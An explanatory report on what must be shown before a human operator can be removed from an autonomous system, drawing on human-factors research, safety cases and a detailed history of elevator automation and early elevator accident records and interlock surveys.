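# When Can a Human Operator Safely Be Removed from an Autonomous System?

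## What an operator does, and what it means to remove one

An operator is a person who controls a running system, approves its actions or watches it, and who can intervene. Elevator attendants, train drivers, airline pilots and control room staff at power stations are operators. So is a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools such as files, programs and the web to carry out multi-step tasks. In many of these jobs, a machine can already do the ordinary work, and the person stays in case something goes wrong. This report is about what the machine's owner must show before removing that person.

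Showing that the machine does the work well only partly answers whether the operator can safely be removed, because the operator also did things that nobody had listed as work.

### Four functions

An operator has four functions: routine control, noticing faults, recovering from them, and answering for the outcome. For a taxi driver, routine control means steering, braking and keeping to the lane. The driver also notices when the brake pedal has gone soft or a passenger looks ill. Recovery might mean pulling over and calling an ambulance, or backing out of a street blocked by a fallen tree. After a collision, the driver stays at the scene, talks to the police, and may lose a licence or face a lawsuit.

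A computer that steers better than a human driver has replaced only the driver's steering. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman lists the jobs that people still do around a driverless taxi, which include supervising it, answering its questions, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining it. Taxi drivers have always done much of this incident work in addition to driving. After a crash, for example, someone may need to check whether a person is trapped under the car, because a car with no sensors underneath cannot detect that. Koopman also argues that a computer cannot answer for the outcome, because it is not a legal person and owes other road users no duty of care. He describes calling the computer "responsible" as "accountability laundering" by the company.

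When an operator leaves, different people or things can take over the operator's functions. A sensor may detect one kind of fault, and a mechanical brake or a repair crew may handle the recovery, but only a person or an organisation can answer for what the system does. Anyone who proposes to remove an operator therefore has to say who or what will take over each function, including those that come up once a year.

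### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the operator's position with the metaphor of a loop. An operator in the loop approves each action before it happens. An operator on the loop watches and can step in. An operator out of the loop is absent when the system acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, contains an early version of this three-way distinction.

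In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system stops and waits, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system carries on, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Their example comes from a standard scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. This one step on the scale reverses the effect of an operator's inattention, which blocks the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

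These labels describe a person's position and don't guarantee good oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging it is in the loop, but Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight. Human Rights Watch likewise classed weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop. One person can also hold several positions at once, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system "has a human in the loop" without naming the action. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

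Reviewing logs the next day is a borderline case. Baum and Laux treat it as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the reviewer can change how the system behaves in future. But the reviewer cannot stop an action that has already taken effect, so the operator was out of the loop for that action.

An empty seat is also weak evidence that the operator has gone, since the person may have moved to a desk somewhere else. Shipping has the clearest rules on this. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State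 Duties and the Architecture of Control* sets out what that responsibility requires. A master who takes over command needs enough time to understand the ship's situation. The override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. The ship and the remote centre should keep their logs for at least 30 days, so that investigators can tell whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

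Neves da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases where a named person holds a responsibility but lacks the information, time or authority to fulfil it. For example, a master ashore cannot fulfil the duty to rescue people in danger at sea unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew. Moving an operator to a remote site therefore preserves the operator's functions only if the engineering supports them, and it makes the system dependent on a data link. Remote assistants for driverless taxis raise the same issue on land. An owner who treats a remote operator as having been removed overstates what the machine has been shown to do alone.

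### Safe states, operating domains and safety cases

How much a system needs an operator depends largely on what happens when part of it fails. The US Department of Energy's *Fail-Safe* entry defines a fail-safe design as one that becomes and remains safe if a component fails or loses its energy. Such a design doesn't need a person to act when that happens. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) entry, from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that engineers should define the safe conditions for the particular application, so there is no general-purpose safe condition to rely on.

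Such a condition is usually called a safe state, one that the system can enter at any time and in which it does no further harm. Some systems have one and some do not. An aircraft, for example, has none until it lands. For a car, the nearest thing is a stop at the roadside. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the state motor vehicle department's text for its new rules on autonomous vehicles, define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, because a car that has stopped in a fast lane is still a hazard.

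In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that an industrial plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and inexpensive. If the process can run for several more minutes without harm, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process. An operator's ability to intervene therefore matters most when a system cannot simply stop and its failures leave someone time to think.

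A safety claim should also specify the system's operating domain, the set of places, tasks and conditions in which a regulator or owner has approved it to run. The California DMV uses the industry's term, "operational design domain", for the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as geography, time of day, weather and type of road. Evidence from inside the domain is little help in predicting what happens outside it, so somebody or something has to detect the boundary, which the operator used to do, often without noticing.

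A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. California now requires manufacturers to describe their safety case when they apply for a permit. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* states that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. The department therefore asks manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the argument. It expects them to keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use, and it reviews the case alongside regular operating data.

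The evidence in a safety case is of four kinds, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

- **Design analysis.** Engineers work through how each part could fail and what would follow. This can cover a fault that has never occurred, provided that somebody thinks of it. For autonomous ships, DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* puts hazard identification, operational limits and fallback arrangements at the centre of the approval case.
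- **Testing.** Testers provoke the fault and observe the response. They learn about the situations they tried and must argue their way to the rest.
- **Operating record.** Someone counts failures against exposure, the number of trips, miles or tasks in which a failure could have occurred. A record can reveal problems nobody imagined, but only after they have happened.
- **Inspection.** An inspector checks that the machine in service is still the one that engineers analysed and tested, after years of wear, repairs and software updates. Inspection cannot rescue a design that was unsafe to begin with.

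A clean operating record is less conclusive than it looks. If a system completes *n* independent trips without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a million perfect trips are compatible with a rate of three failures per million. If the operator was on board, the record reflects the combined performance of the machine and the operator, and it isn't enough to determine how the machine would have done alone.

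The choice of what to count also matters. The California DMV used to collect reports of every time a test car left autonomous mode, but dropped the measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement covers takeovers that follow a system failure. For ships, Neves da Luz argues that regulators may learn more from near misses and unsuccessful interventions than from a count of voyages without casualties.

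### Why a person on watch is not automatically the safe choice

Keeping the operator may not be the cautious choice, even though the evidence for removing one can fall short in many ways. Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks is the classic argument for this.

The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. But designers also make errors, which the operator later has to deal with. The operator is also left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Two duties usually remain, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

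Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use, and people learn it properly only by seeing the results of their own decisions. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

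The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry gets no such preparation. By then something is already wrong and requires unusual actions, so an operator who is now less skilled has to do a job that takes more skill than average.

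Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites more recent research with similar findings. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not help much either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

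The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Human judgment is a poor standard for this if it was inadequate for making the decisions in the first place. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Training can help with some of it, but operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, even in a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

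Bainbridge's paper synthesizes other people's studies, which did not all agree. In one pair of results it reports, manual control gave better overall performance on a single simple task, while an autopilot gave better performance in a complex cockpit simulator. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch judges the problems still unresolved and cites an experiment in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version.

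*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a more recent example from medicine, a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could account for some of the drop. The paper also models why a rational organisation might let skill decline. The better an automated checker works, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working. In an example with assumed values, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors in normal operation and 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

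*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies much the same argument as Bainbridge's to AI agents, and adds that people tire when they have to approve one request after another. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

People can still be a useful safeguard. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability only as a liability, since few of the usual safety measures would work without people who adapt them. Nuclear plants still rely on operators, and regulators require them to stay in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and must pass an operating test every year.

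The sensible comparison, then, is between the machine alone and the human-machine pair as it really performs. A little arithmetic shows how much can turn on this. Suppose the machine makes *e* dangerous errors per million trips. The operator notices a fraction *d* of them in time, recovers from a fraction *r* of those, and causes *h* accidents per million trips through mistaken interventions. The pair then has

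*e*(1 − *dr*) + *h*

accidents per million trips. Let *e* be 10. An ideal operator, with *d* and *r* both at 0.95 and *h* at zero, brings the figure down to about 1. A bored and unpractised one, with *d* at 0.5, *r* at 0.6 and *h* at 1, leaves it at 8. Now suppose that engineers redesign the machine to run alone, with a dependable safe state, and that it has 5 accidents per million trips. It is five times worse than the pair on paper and clearly better than the pair in service.

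These numbers are invented, and with a different operator the answer could easily be the opposite. The owner has to measure *d* and *r* on people who have sat through months of uneventful shifts, because volunteers fresh from training would make operators look better than they are. Gan and Gan propose tests of this kind, which compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without the automated checker running.

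## How elevators came to run without an operator, 1853 to 1950

The elevator is the best-known machine that no longer has an operator. The economist James Bessen found that elevator operator was the only American occupation to have disappeared mostly because of automation, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60 years* (2017).

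Between 1853 and 1950, engineers automated the elevator operator's tasks a few at a time. For much of that period, the operator stayed in the car with less to do.

### What the operator did

An early elevator operator drove the car with a handle, pushing it forward to go down and pulling it back to go up. Stopping level with the landing was the hard part. According to the Museum of American Heritage (2003), a skilled operator could do it in one smooth movement, while a less skilled one jogged the car up and down until its floor lined up with the landing. The operator also opened and closed the doors, and decided when the car was too full to stop for more people.

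Answering calls also took some mental work. The architectural historian Lee Gray describes the equipment of 1913 in *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century*, published in the trade magazine Elevator World. A lamp in the car flashed a floor and a half before the landing where someone was waiting. The operator had to notice the flash, work out the car's position and stop at the second landing after it. In large buildings a supervisor in the lobby, called the starter, sent the cars off at fixed intervals and kept in touch with the operators by buzzer and telephone.

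Passengers also felt safer with an operator in the car, as Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* points out. Devices eventually took over all of the operator's work.

| Task | What took it over | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the car and choosing its direction | Push buttons | Patents from 1886 |
| Stopping at the right floor | Floor controller | Patent applications of 1891 and 1897 |
| Keeping the car still while a door is open | Door interlock | Mechanical in 1859, electrical in 1897 |
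| Levelling the car with the landing | Automatic levelling | Patents of 1903 and 1913, general use in the 1920s |
| Choosing which calls to answer, and in what order | Collective control | Patent applications of 1925 |
| Closing the doors without hitting anyone | Power doors with sensors | 1920s to 1950 |
| Spacing the cars (the starter's job) | Group control | 1950 |
| Judging whether the car is full | Weight or floor-space sensors | By the early 1950s |
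| Reassuring and instructing passengers | Recorded voices | 1954 and 1955 |

### The brake and the door interlock

Before the 1850s, a hoist fell to the bottom of its shaft if the rope broke. In 1853 the mechanic Elisha Otis sold his first elevator with a brake to prevent this. According to Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators*, Otis fixed a flat cart spring to the roof of the hoist, and the pull of the rope kept the spring under tension. When the rope failed, the spring pushed a shoe at each end into notches in the guide rails. In 1854 Otis stood on a raised platform at a New York exhibition and ordered the rope cut. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped, according to the Otis company's timeline, *Our history*.

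The brake gave the elevator a safe state, because a car held on its rails stays there without power or human action. It did not take over a task from the operator, who could not have caught a falling car.

The first version of the brake was less dependable than the demonstration suggested. In *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*, Gray describes an accident in a New York factory in February 1861. Workers had just replaced the rope on an Otis elevator but had not secured it properly. The rope came loose when the car was at the fifth floor, and the brake did not engage until the car reached the second. The force of the stop killed an employee. Otis reported that the car's frame had bent and blocked the spring. He added that he had never guaranteed perfect safety, because it depended partly on the operator's "reasonable care and usage".

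Another weakness was that the spring responded only to a slack rope. A broken rope could drag against something and stay taut enough to hold the brake off until the car was moving too fast to stop safely. In 1865 Otis's son Charles patented a brake that responded to speed instead. The moving car turned a governor, a set of spinning weights, which applied the brake when the car went too fast, whatever the cause.

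The doors needed a different kind of protection, the interlock, which makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition is met, such as a door being closed. An elevator needs one interlock to keep a landing door from opening onto an empty shaft, and another to keep the car from moving while a door is open. A mill hoist in Belper, England, had the first kind by 1835, a gate that would not open unless the platform was at the landing. Albert Betteley patented the second kind in 1859. Operators at the time controlled the car by pulling a rope, and Betteley's cams and springs gripped that rope while the car door was open so that nobody could pull it.

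Elevators were dangerous even with an operator on board. In Henn's (2015) radio report, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Gray describes businessmen who jumped into a car as it was leaving. If one tripped and lay half in and half out, the operator had no time to stop. An interlock prevents this accident without relying on anyone's reaction time, because it keeps the car at the landing until the door has closed.

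### Push buttons

The first push-button elevators still needed someone to drive them. In 1886 the Boston engineer John Clark applied for a patent on a car with one button for up and one for down. The car moved only while a finger stayed on the button, so the rider had to judge when to let go. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an 1891 design by Andrew Coyle that removed the need for this judgment. It had a button in the car for every floor and a call button at every landing, and each needed only a single press. A metal band moved in step with the car, over a shorter distance. When a cam on the band reached the switch for the chosen floor, it broke the circuit and the car stopped.

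Coyle also had to decide what should happen when two people wanted the car at once. A switch under the car floor detected a passenger's weight and disabled the landing buttons, so nobody outside could call an occupied car away. As a result, the elevator could serve only one person or group at a time.

The Otis engineer John Ihlder combined these ideas in 1897 in a machine for private houses. A chain from the motor turned a drum that carried a spiral strip of metal, and the drum's position matched the car's. Contacts resting on the strip connected to the floor buttons, so the machine could stop the car at the chosen floor. It slowed the car automatically before each stop. Any open door broke the circuit and kept the car from moving.

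Otis sold this elevator from 1898 and promised in a brochure that a child could operate it safely. In 1902 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted engineering, examined one. With an operator in the car, the committee wrote in a report quoted in Elevator World, "a great deal can be left to the discretion of the operator". For unskilled riders with nobody nearby to correct their mistakes, the designers had to provide in advance for every combination of events. The committee tried all the combinations it could think of on a working machine in Philadelphia and recommended the inventors for a medal.

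### Levelling, and why better machines kept their operators

A slow elevator that stopped roughly level was good enough for a private house, but an office tower needed a faster and more accurate one. Even good operators struggled at high speed. Otis's centenary history, *Otis Elevator Company*, notes that builders limited hydraulic elevators to 600 or 700 feet per minute because operators could not control anything faster.

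Automatic levelling required two inventions. In 1903 Harold Rowntree patented a way to switch from the main motor to a small, slow one as the car approached a landing, which slowed the car to around 15 feet per minute. In 1913 August Sundh patented a way to align the car over the last few inches. A controller on the car tracked its position in the shaft and reversed the motor to bring the car back if it overshot. Otis dates its own version to 1915, when the US Navy used it on minelaying ships. Commercial buildings got it after the war.

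In 1924 Otis introduced Signal Control. The operator pressed buttons and worked the doors, and the machine controlled everything else. It could stop a car accurately from twice the speed possible by hand. The operators stayed, and their elevators became more valuable because faster cars made taller buildings economical. The Empire State Building opened with 58 Signal Control elevators, each with an operator.

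### Collective control

A house elevator that served one rider at a time was impractical in a building where dozens of people were waiting. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, filed patent applications for a system that could serve all the waiting riders. The industry called it collective control.

Each landing had an up button and a down button, and the controller stored every call. A car travelling down stopped for everyone who wanted to go down, in the order it reached them, and left the people going up for another trip. If a passenger started down from the eighth floor while others were waiting to go down from the fifth and the third, the car stopped at five, then at three, and carried all of them to the ground floor. If someone had called the car and walked away, it waited a few seconds and moved on. Where a building had several cars, only one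 stopped for each call, and the others started up as demand grew.

The engineers designed versions with and without an operator, and Elevator World compares the two control panels. The operator's panel had a switch for skipping floors when the car was full, another for running at half speed, and a wheel for reversing direction in the middle of a trip. An emergency switch behind a glass cover let the car run with its doors open, for example in a fire. The passenger's panel had only floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch. Gray sees the long list of controls as evidence that the inventors were reluctant to take the operator out of large buildings. The designers also let only trained operators, not the public, override the door protection in an emergency.

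### One trip in eight steps

The passenger did a surprising amount of the work on an "automatic" elevator. Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, breaks a trip on the early push-button machines into eight steps, and collective control did not remove any of them:

1. Press the button on the landing to call the car.
2. When it arrives, open the shaft door and the car door.
3. Step in.
4. Close both doors.
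5. Press the button for the destination.
6. When the car stops, open the doors.
7. Step out.
8. Close the doors again.

The machine only moved and stopped the car, between steps 1 and 2 and again between steps 5 and 6. In six of the eight steps, the passenger just walked or used a door handle, and step 8 was easy to forget. A passenger who left a door open on the ninth floor stranded the car there, because the interlock would not let it move. The interlock could prevent a death, but somebody still had to get the elevator back into service. In 1895, the inventor Cyprien Mailloux planned for this with an arrow at each landing that showed where a door stood open and a button that sounded an alarm on that floor.

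Power-operated doors could have saved the passenger four of the steps, and they existed by the mid-1920s. Otis fitted them to the version with an operator. They began to open as the car came within a few inches of the landing, and the operator closed them with a lever once everyone was clear. Nobody at the time explained why the passenger version lacked them. Gray suggests the power doors of the day may have been too crude to use safely without an operator. This seems likely, because someone or something has to check whether a person is in the way of a closing door. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers patented a light beam and photoelectric cell that made a closing door reopen if anyone stepped into the entrance. By 1950 Otis was selling a door with an electronic detection zone, which Otis (1960) advertised as reversing before it touched the passenger.

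### Operators for the rush hour

In the 1920s, some owners compromised with dual control, in which a switch in the elevator changed it from manual to push-button operation. An operator ran the elevator during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the day, so the building needed only one part-time operator. This removed the operator first from the easy hours, when a slow passenger delayed nobody else.

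The main attraction of automatic elevators was saving operators' wages. An Otis representative told building managers in 1927 that two apartment elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Sellers also complained about the operators. A 1926 article in an architecture magazine said that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways".

Busy office buildings had reasons to keep their operators anyway. If passengers had to open and close two doors by hand at each stop, one hesitant person could delay a full car and everyone waiting on other floors. The cars also had to stay spaced apart. Nearly everyone wanted to go up at nine in the morning and down at five in the afternoon. Collective control could assign a car to each call, but the starter in the lobby still decided how the whole group should run at each time of day.

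### Dallas, 1950

Otis automated the starter's job with a system called Autotronic. According to Otis's timeline, the system was first installed in 1950 in the 11-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, which became the first building with high-speed Otis elevators that had no operators. A building in New Orleans with four cars followed in October. When one car left the ground floor, another started down from the top to replace it, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW: The Autotronic Elevator* (2011).

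The controller also varied the elevators' trips with the time of day. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an installation in Evanston, Illinois, that made as many up trips as possible in the morning and concentrated on down trips at closing time. Otis told the magazine that self-service was practical in busy office buildings for the first time. The system cost only 2½ percent more to install than elevators with operators, so the owner of a new building could avoid operators' wages for little extra money.

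### Replacing the operator's judgment

Automatic elevators still had no substitute for some of the small judgments that operators had made without thinking. Inventors looked for substitutes in the early 1950s, and Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes several of their ideas.

Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee, worked on two of these problems in 1953. One was that people getting in collided with people getting out. If a passenger inside the car had pressed the button for a floor, Lerch's system flashed the word "OUT" on a sign above the door, because somebody was about to get out at that floor. A 12-storey building in San Antonio installed the system in early 1954.

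Lerch's other problem was how to make a full car pass a landing without stopping. An operator could see that there was no room and drive past. Other engineers had tried to detect a full car with a weight sensor, but Lerch objected that people's weights vary too much and that the sensors were hard to keep accurate. He proposed a floor made of small panels on springs, each with a switch underneath. When people were standing on most of the panels, the car would stop answering calls. His patent drawings still show an operator in the car.

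In a patent application of May 1950, Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, wrote that elevators without operators were still not practical in office buildings with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operators out of the cars and to a console on the ground floor. A television camera in each car would show the entrance to an operator, who would ask passengers where they were going, press the button and send the car off. Shirley received the patent in 1952. His design would have saved floor space in each car and let a few people run many cars, but an operator would still have had to start every trip.

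The last substitute for the operator was a recorded voice. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a Westinghouse system of 1954 that played messages, such as a request to press a floor button or let go of the door. If the car broke down, a recording told passengers that a protective device had stopped it and that they should press the alarm bell to call the engineer. Otis introduced its own version a year later. The recording could keep passengers calm, but the job of getting them out had passed from the operator to the building's engineer.

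### Did a strike remove the operators?

Writers on driverless cars often tell a simpler story. In Henn's version, the driverless elevator arrived in 1900 and the public hated it. Passengers walked in, saw no operator and walked out. In 1945 New York's elevator operators went on strike, which cost $100 million in lost taxes, and building owners demanded a change. Elevator companies then won the public over with reassuring advertisements, a recorded voice and a big red stop button.

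In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) admits telling this story before and now rejects part of it. Miller accepts that about 25 years passed between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower where one did, but denies that the strike ended the delay and credits a combination of more ordinary forces.

The two accounts count from different starting points. Henn counts about 50 years from the push-button house elevator, while Miller's 25 years fits the time from the collective control patents to Dallas. Miller's is the fairer comparison for offices, because the elevator of 1900 could not have handled an office crowd even if passengers had been willing to ride without an operator.

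On 24 September 1945, 15,000 operators, doormen, porters and other building workers went on strike, according to Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York*. More than one and a half million people stayed home or stood around in the streets. Freeman puts the estimated loss to the whole economy at $100 million and says that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. A full week at that rate would come to $56 million, so Henn appears to have confused the economic loss with the lost taxes. An arbitrator settled the dispute on terms that favoured the strikers. *Skyscraper Strike Ends* (1934) reported a union victory in an earlier New York elevator strike, and operators kept their jobs for decades afterwards.

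Employment did not collapse after 1945 either. The Census Bureau counted about 68,000 elevator operators in the United States in 1930 and 87,000 in 1940. In 1950, five years after the strike, it counted between 94,000 and 97,000, depending on the classification. The number fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Employment thus rose until 1950 while machines were taking over more and more of the job. This fits Bessen's general point that employment in a job can grow while part of it is automated, and has to fall only when all of it is.

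Costs explain the timing of the decline fairly well. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reprinted news report from November 1963, gave a union president's estimate that the number of operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. The Empire State Building was only then about to start converting. The plan was to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. This meant saving roughly $6,200 a year per operator, compared with about $1,000 in the Otis estimate of 1927, with neither figure adjusted for inflation. The choice was much easier for owners putting up new buildings, because the automatic system added only a few percent to the price of the elevators.

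There were also few new office buildings to put them in before the war ended. The New Orleans building of 1950 began a local boom after two decades with almost no commercial construction. Otis's orders in 1946 were 42 percent above their previous peak in 1929. A good part of the 25-year gap may therefore be due to the Depression and the war.

Public fear kept some operators at work after elevators could run without them, but it played a smaller part than in the popular story. In 1954 The New Yorker reported that many owners were putting operators in their new automatic elevators until tenants became "brave enough" to press the buttons themselves. Fear cannot explain why busy buildings kept operators before 1950, because no suitable automatic elevator existed for them, and residents of some houses and small apartment buildings were already riding alone.

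By 1963, some riders were also afraid of being attacked. The same news report describes young women who would not get into an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were on board. The operator had been a witness on every trip, although nobody had listed that as part of the job. The police had no figures showing that crime had risen, but some new buildings put cameras in their elevators and had the doorman watch the screens.

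The strike may still have led some owners to decide in 1945 to order automatic elevators as soon as a good system came on the market. Employment figures cannot show this, and checking it would take a count of orders for each year before and after the strike. The strength of public fear is just as hard to measure, because The New Yorker's remark is a journalist's impression and does not separate nervous tenants from cautious owners.

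Owners and manufacturers argued mostly about wages, speed and service. But Lerch, an inventor with a product to sell, claimed in a patent application that automatic elevators were "substantially safer" than manual ones because doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgment. Only accident records could show whether this was true.

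## The codes, inspections and accident records behind unattended elevators

Before 1920, nobody collected national figures on elevator accidents in the United States. According to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*, cities and states counted accidents differently, and some records covered only factories. Two engineers at the US Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, produced the first national figures to settle a dispute about doors.

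### How people died

The Bureau was helping the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) write a national safety code, and the most controversial question was how to protect the doors between the landings and the shaft. For *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) gathered accident records to find out what killed people, and Bureau staff inspected thousands of landings in 1918 and 1919 to see whether the existing door protection worked.

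Manhattan's coroners recorded 721 elevator deaths from 1907 to 1918. Moving cars crushed 335 of these people against a sill or door frame, and 292 fell down the shaft. Other causes, including broken cables and falling cars, accounted for 94 deaths, or 13 percent. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, falling elevators killed 24 of the 401 people who died in elevator accidents between 1904 and early 1916. Most people now died at the doors, and the falling car that Otis had dramatised in 1854 was a small part of the danger.

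An operator in the car could do little about this. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) describes a death in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906. A man waiting on the seventh floor saw the shaft doors half open and stepped forward, but the car was at the sixth floor. He fell onto its roof, rolled to the side and died of his injuries, although the operator stopped the car as soon as he shouted. In a one-line summary, the coroner wrote that the man had tried to board before the gates closed. If other summaries were as imprecise, the causes in the official tables are only approximate.

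A good interlock guards against both main causes of death, crushing and falls. In their abstract, Oakes and Dickinson estimated that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8 percent of all fatal accidents. In the body of the paper, however, that figure applies only to members of the public, and the figure for industrial employees is 54 percent.

The figure for the public comes from newspaper reports from January 1913 to July 1918, which the engineers had hired clipping bureaus to collect. Of the 407 members of the public whose deaths were reported, 300 fell into the shaft or were caught by the car at a door. Elevator World calls the method "thorough (but decidedly unscientific)". But the coroners' records, which did not depend on what editors found newsworthy, show an even larger share of deaths at the doors, 87 percent in Manhattan and 80 percent in Cook County. The estimate is weaker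 in assuming that every interlock works.

### Whether the interlocks worked

Oakes and Dickinson tested that assumption in a field survey. They sorted buildings into three classes by elevator traffic and maintenance. Class A buildings, such as large office buildings and first-class hotels, had heavy traffic and a regular maintenance service. Class B buildings had heavy traffic but no regular maintenance beyond an occasional oiling by a handyman. The engineers expected this class to contain most of the elevators in almost any city. Class C buildings, such as warehouses and small shops, had little traffic and little maintenance.

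The table shows how many of the landings with an interlock or door contact had one that did not work.

| Area | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cities of Pennsylvania | 10 of 149 | 36 of 313 | 1 of 51 |
| New Jersey | 19 of 845 | 53 of 350 | 1 of 44 |
| Philadelphia | 9 of 404 | 57 of 99 | none inspected |
| Uptown New York | none inspected | 50 of 229 | none inspected |
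| Downtown New York | 2 of 1,926 | none inspected | none inspected |
| Total | 40 of 3,324 (1.2%) | 196 of 991 (19.8%) | 2 of 95 (2.1%) |

The devices in busy, neglected buildings failed about 16 times as often as those in busy, well-kept ones. One group of buildings in Philadelphia, which the city's inspector had evidently overlooked, accounts for 29 of the class B failures, but the class B rate would still be about 17 percent without them. Maintenance does not explain the whole difference, because the downtown New York buildings had also bought better devices. Good interlocks were also inexpensive to maintain. Many in Philadelphia had run for 15 years or more with total repairs of no more than a dollar per landing.

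The type of device mattered too. In New Jersey, 44 of 329 electric door contacts had failed. Even a working contact provided only one of an interlock's two protections. It kept the car still while the door was open, but only an ordinary latch held the door shut when the car was elsewhere. The Bureau examined several hundred of these latches and found 30 percent out of order. In uptown New York, where the city did not require interlocks, more than nine in ten landings had only the latch.

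Philadelphia required interlocks on passenger elevators. In 1918, one passenger and three operators or mechanics died on those elevators. Another 19 people died on freight equipment, which the law did not cover. Oakes and Dickinson considered this a remarkable tribute to the interlock, but one year is a short record, and they did not say how many trips either kind of elevator had made. Freight elevators were also more dangerous in other ways. Many were open platforms, and Elevator World describes workers jumping on and off them while they moved.

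### The emergency switch

An interlock can also trap people, because if a door contact fails while the car is between floors, the car stays there. Oakes and Dickinson therefore wanted every car with interlocks to have an emergency release, a switch that turns off the door protection. The release also kept one faulty contact from putting a car out of service during rush hour in a busy office building.

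The usual release was a push-button switch, sometimes behind a glass cover, that stayed in the position someone had left it. To find out how people used it, the Bureau checked 43 elevators serving 504 landings in uptown New York. The door protection worked at only 225 of the landings, or 44.6 percent. At 148 landings, or 29.4 percent, the equipment was sound but someone had left the emergency switch on. At the remaining 131, or 26.0 percent, the protection had broken down, and the elevator was running with the switch on or the system disconnected.

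Flipping the switch turned off the protection at every landing the car served, and according to Oakes and Dickinson it was likely to stay off for weeks or months. They proposed a spring-loaded switch that would turn the protection off only while the operator held it in the emergency position. The operator could still bring a stalled car to a landing, but the protection would return once the operator let go, so nobody could leave it off by forgetting.

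People can defeat a spring by wedging it, so the proposed rule also required the switch to be hard to tamper with or "plug". In the same part of New York, the engineers found 22 cars with an electric contact on the car gate, and someone had tied up or plugged the contact in seven of them.

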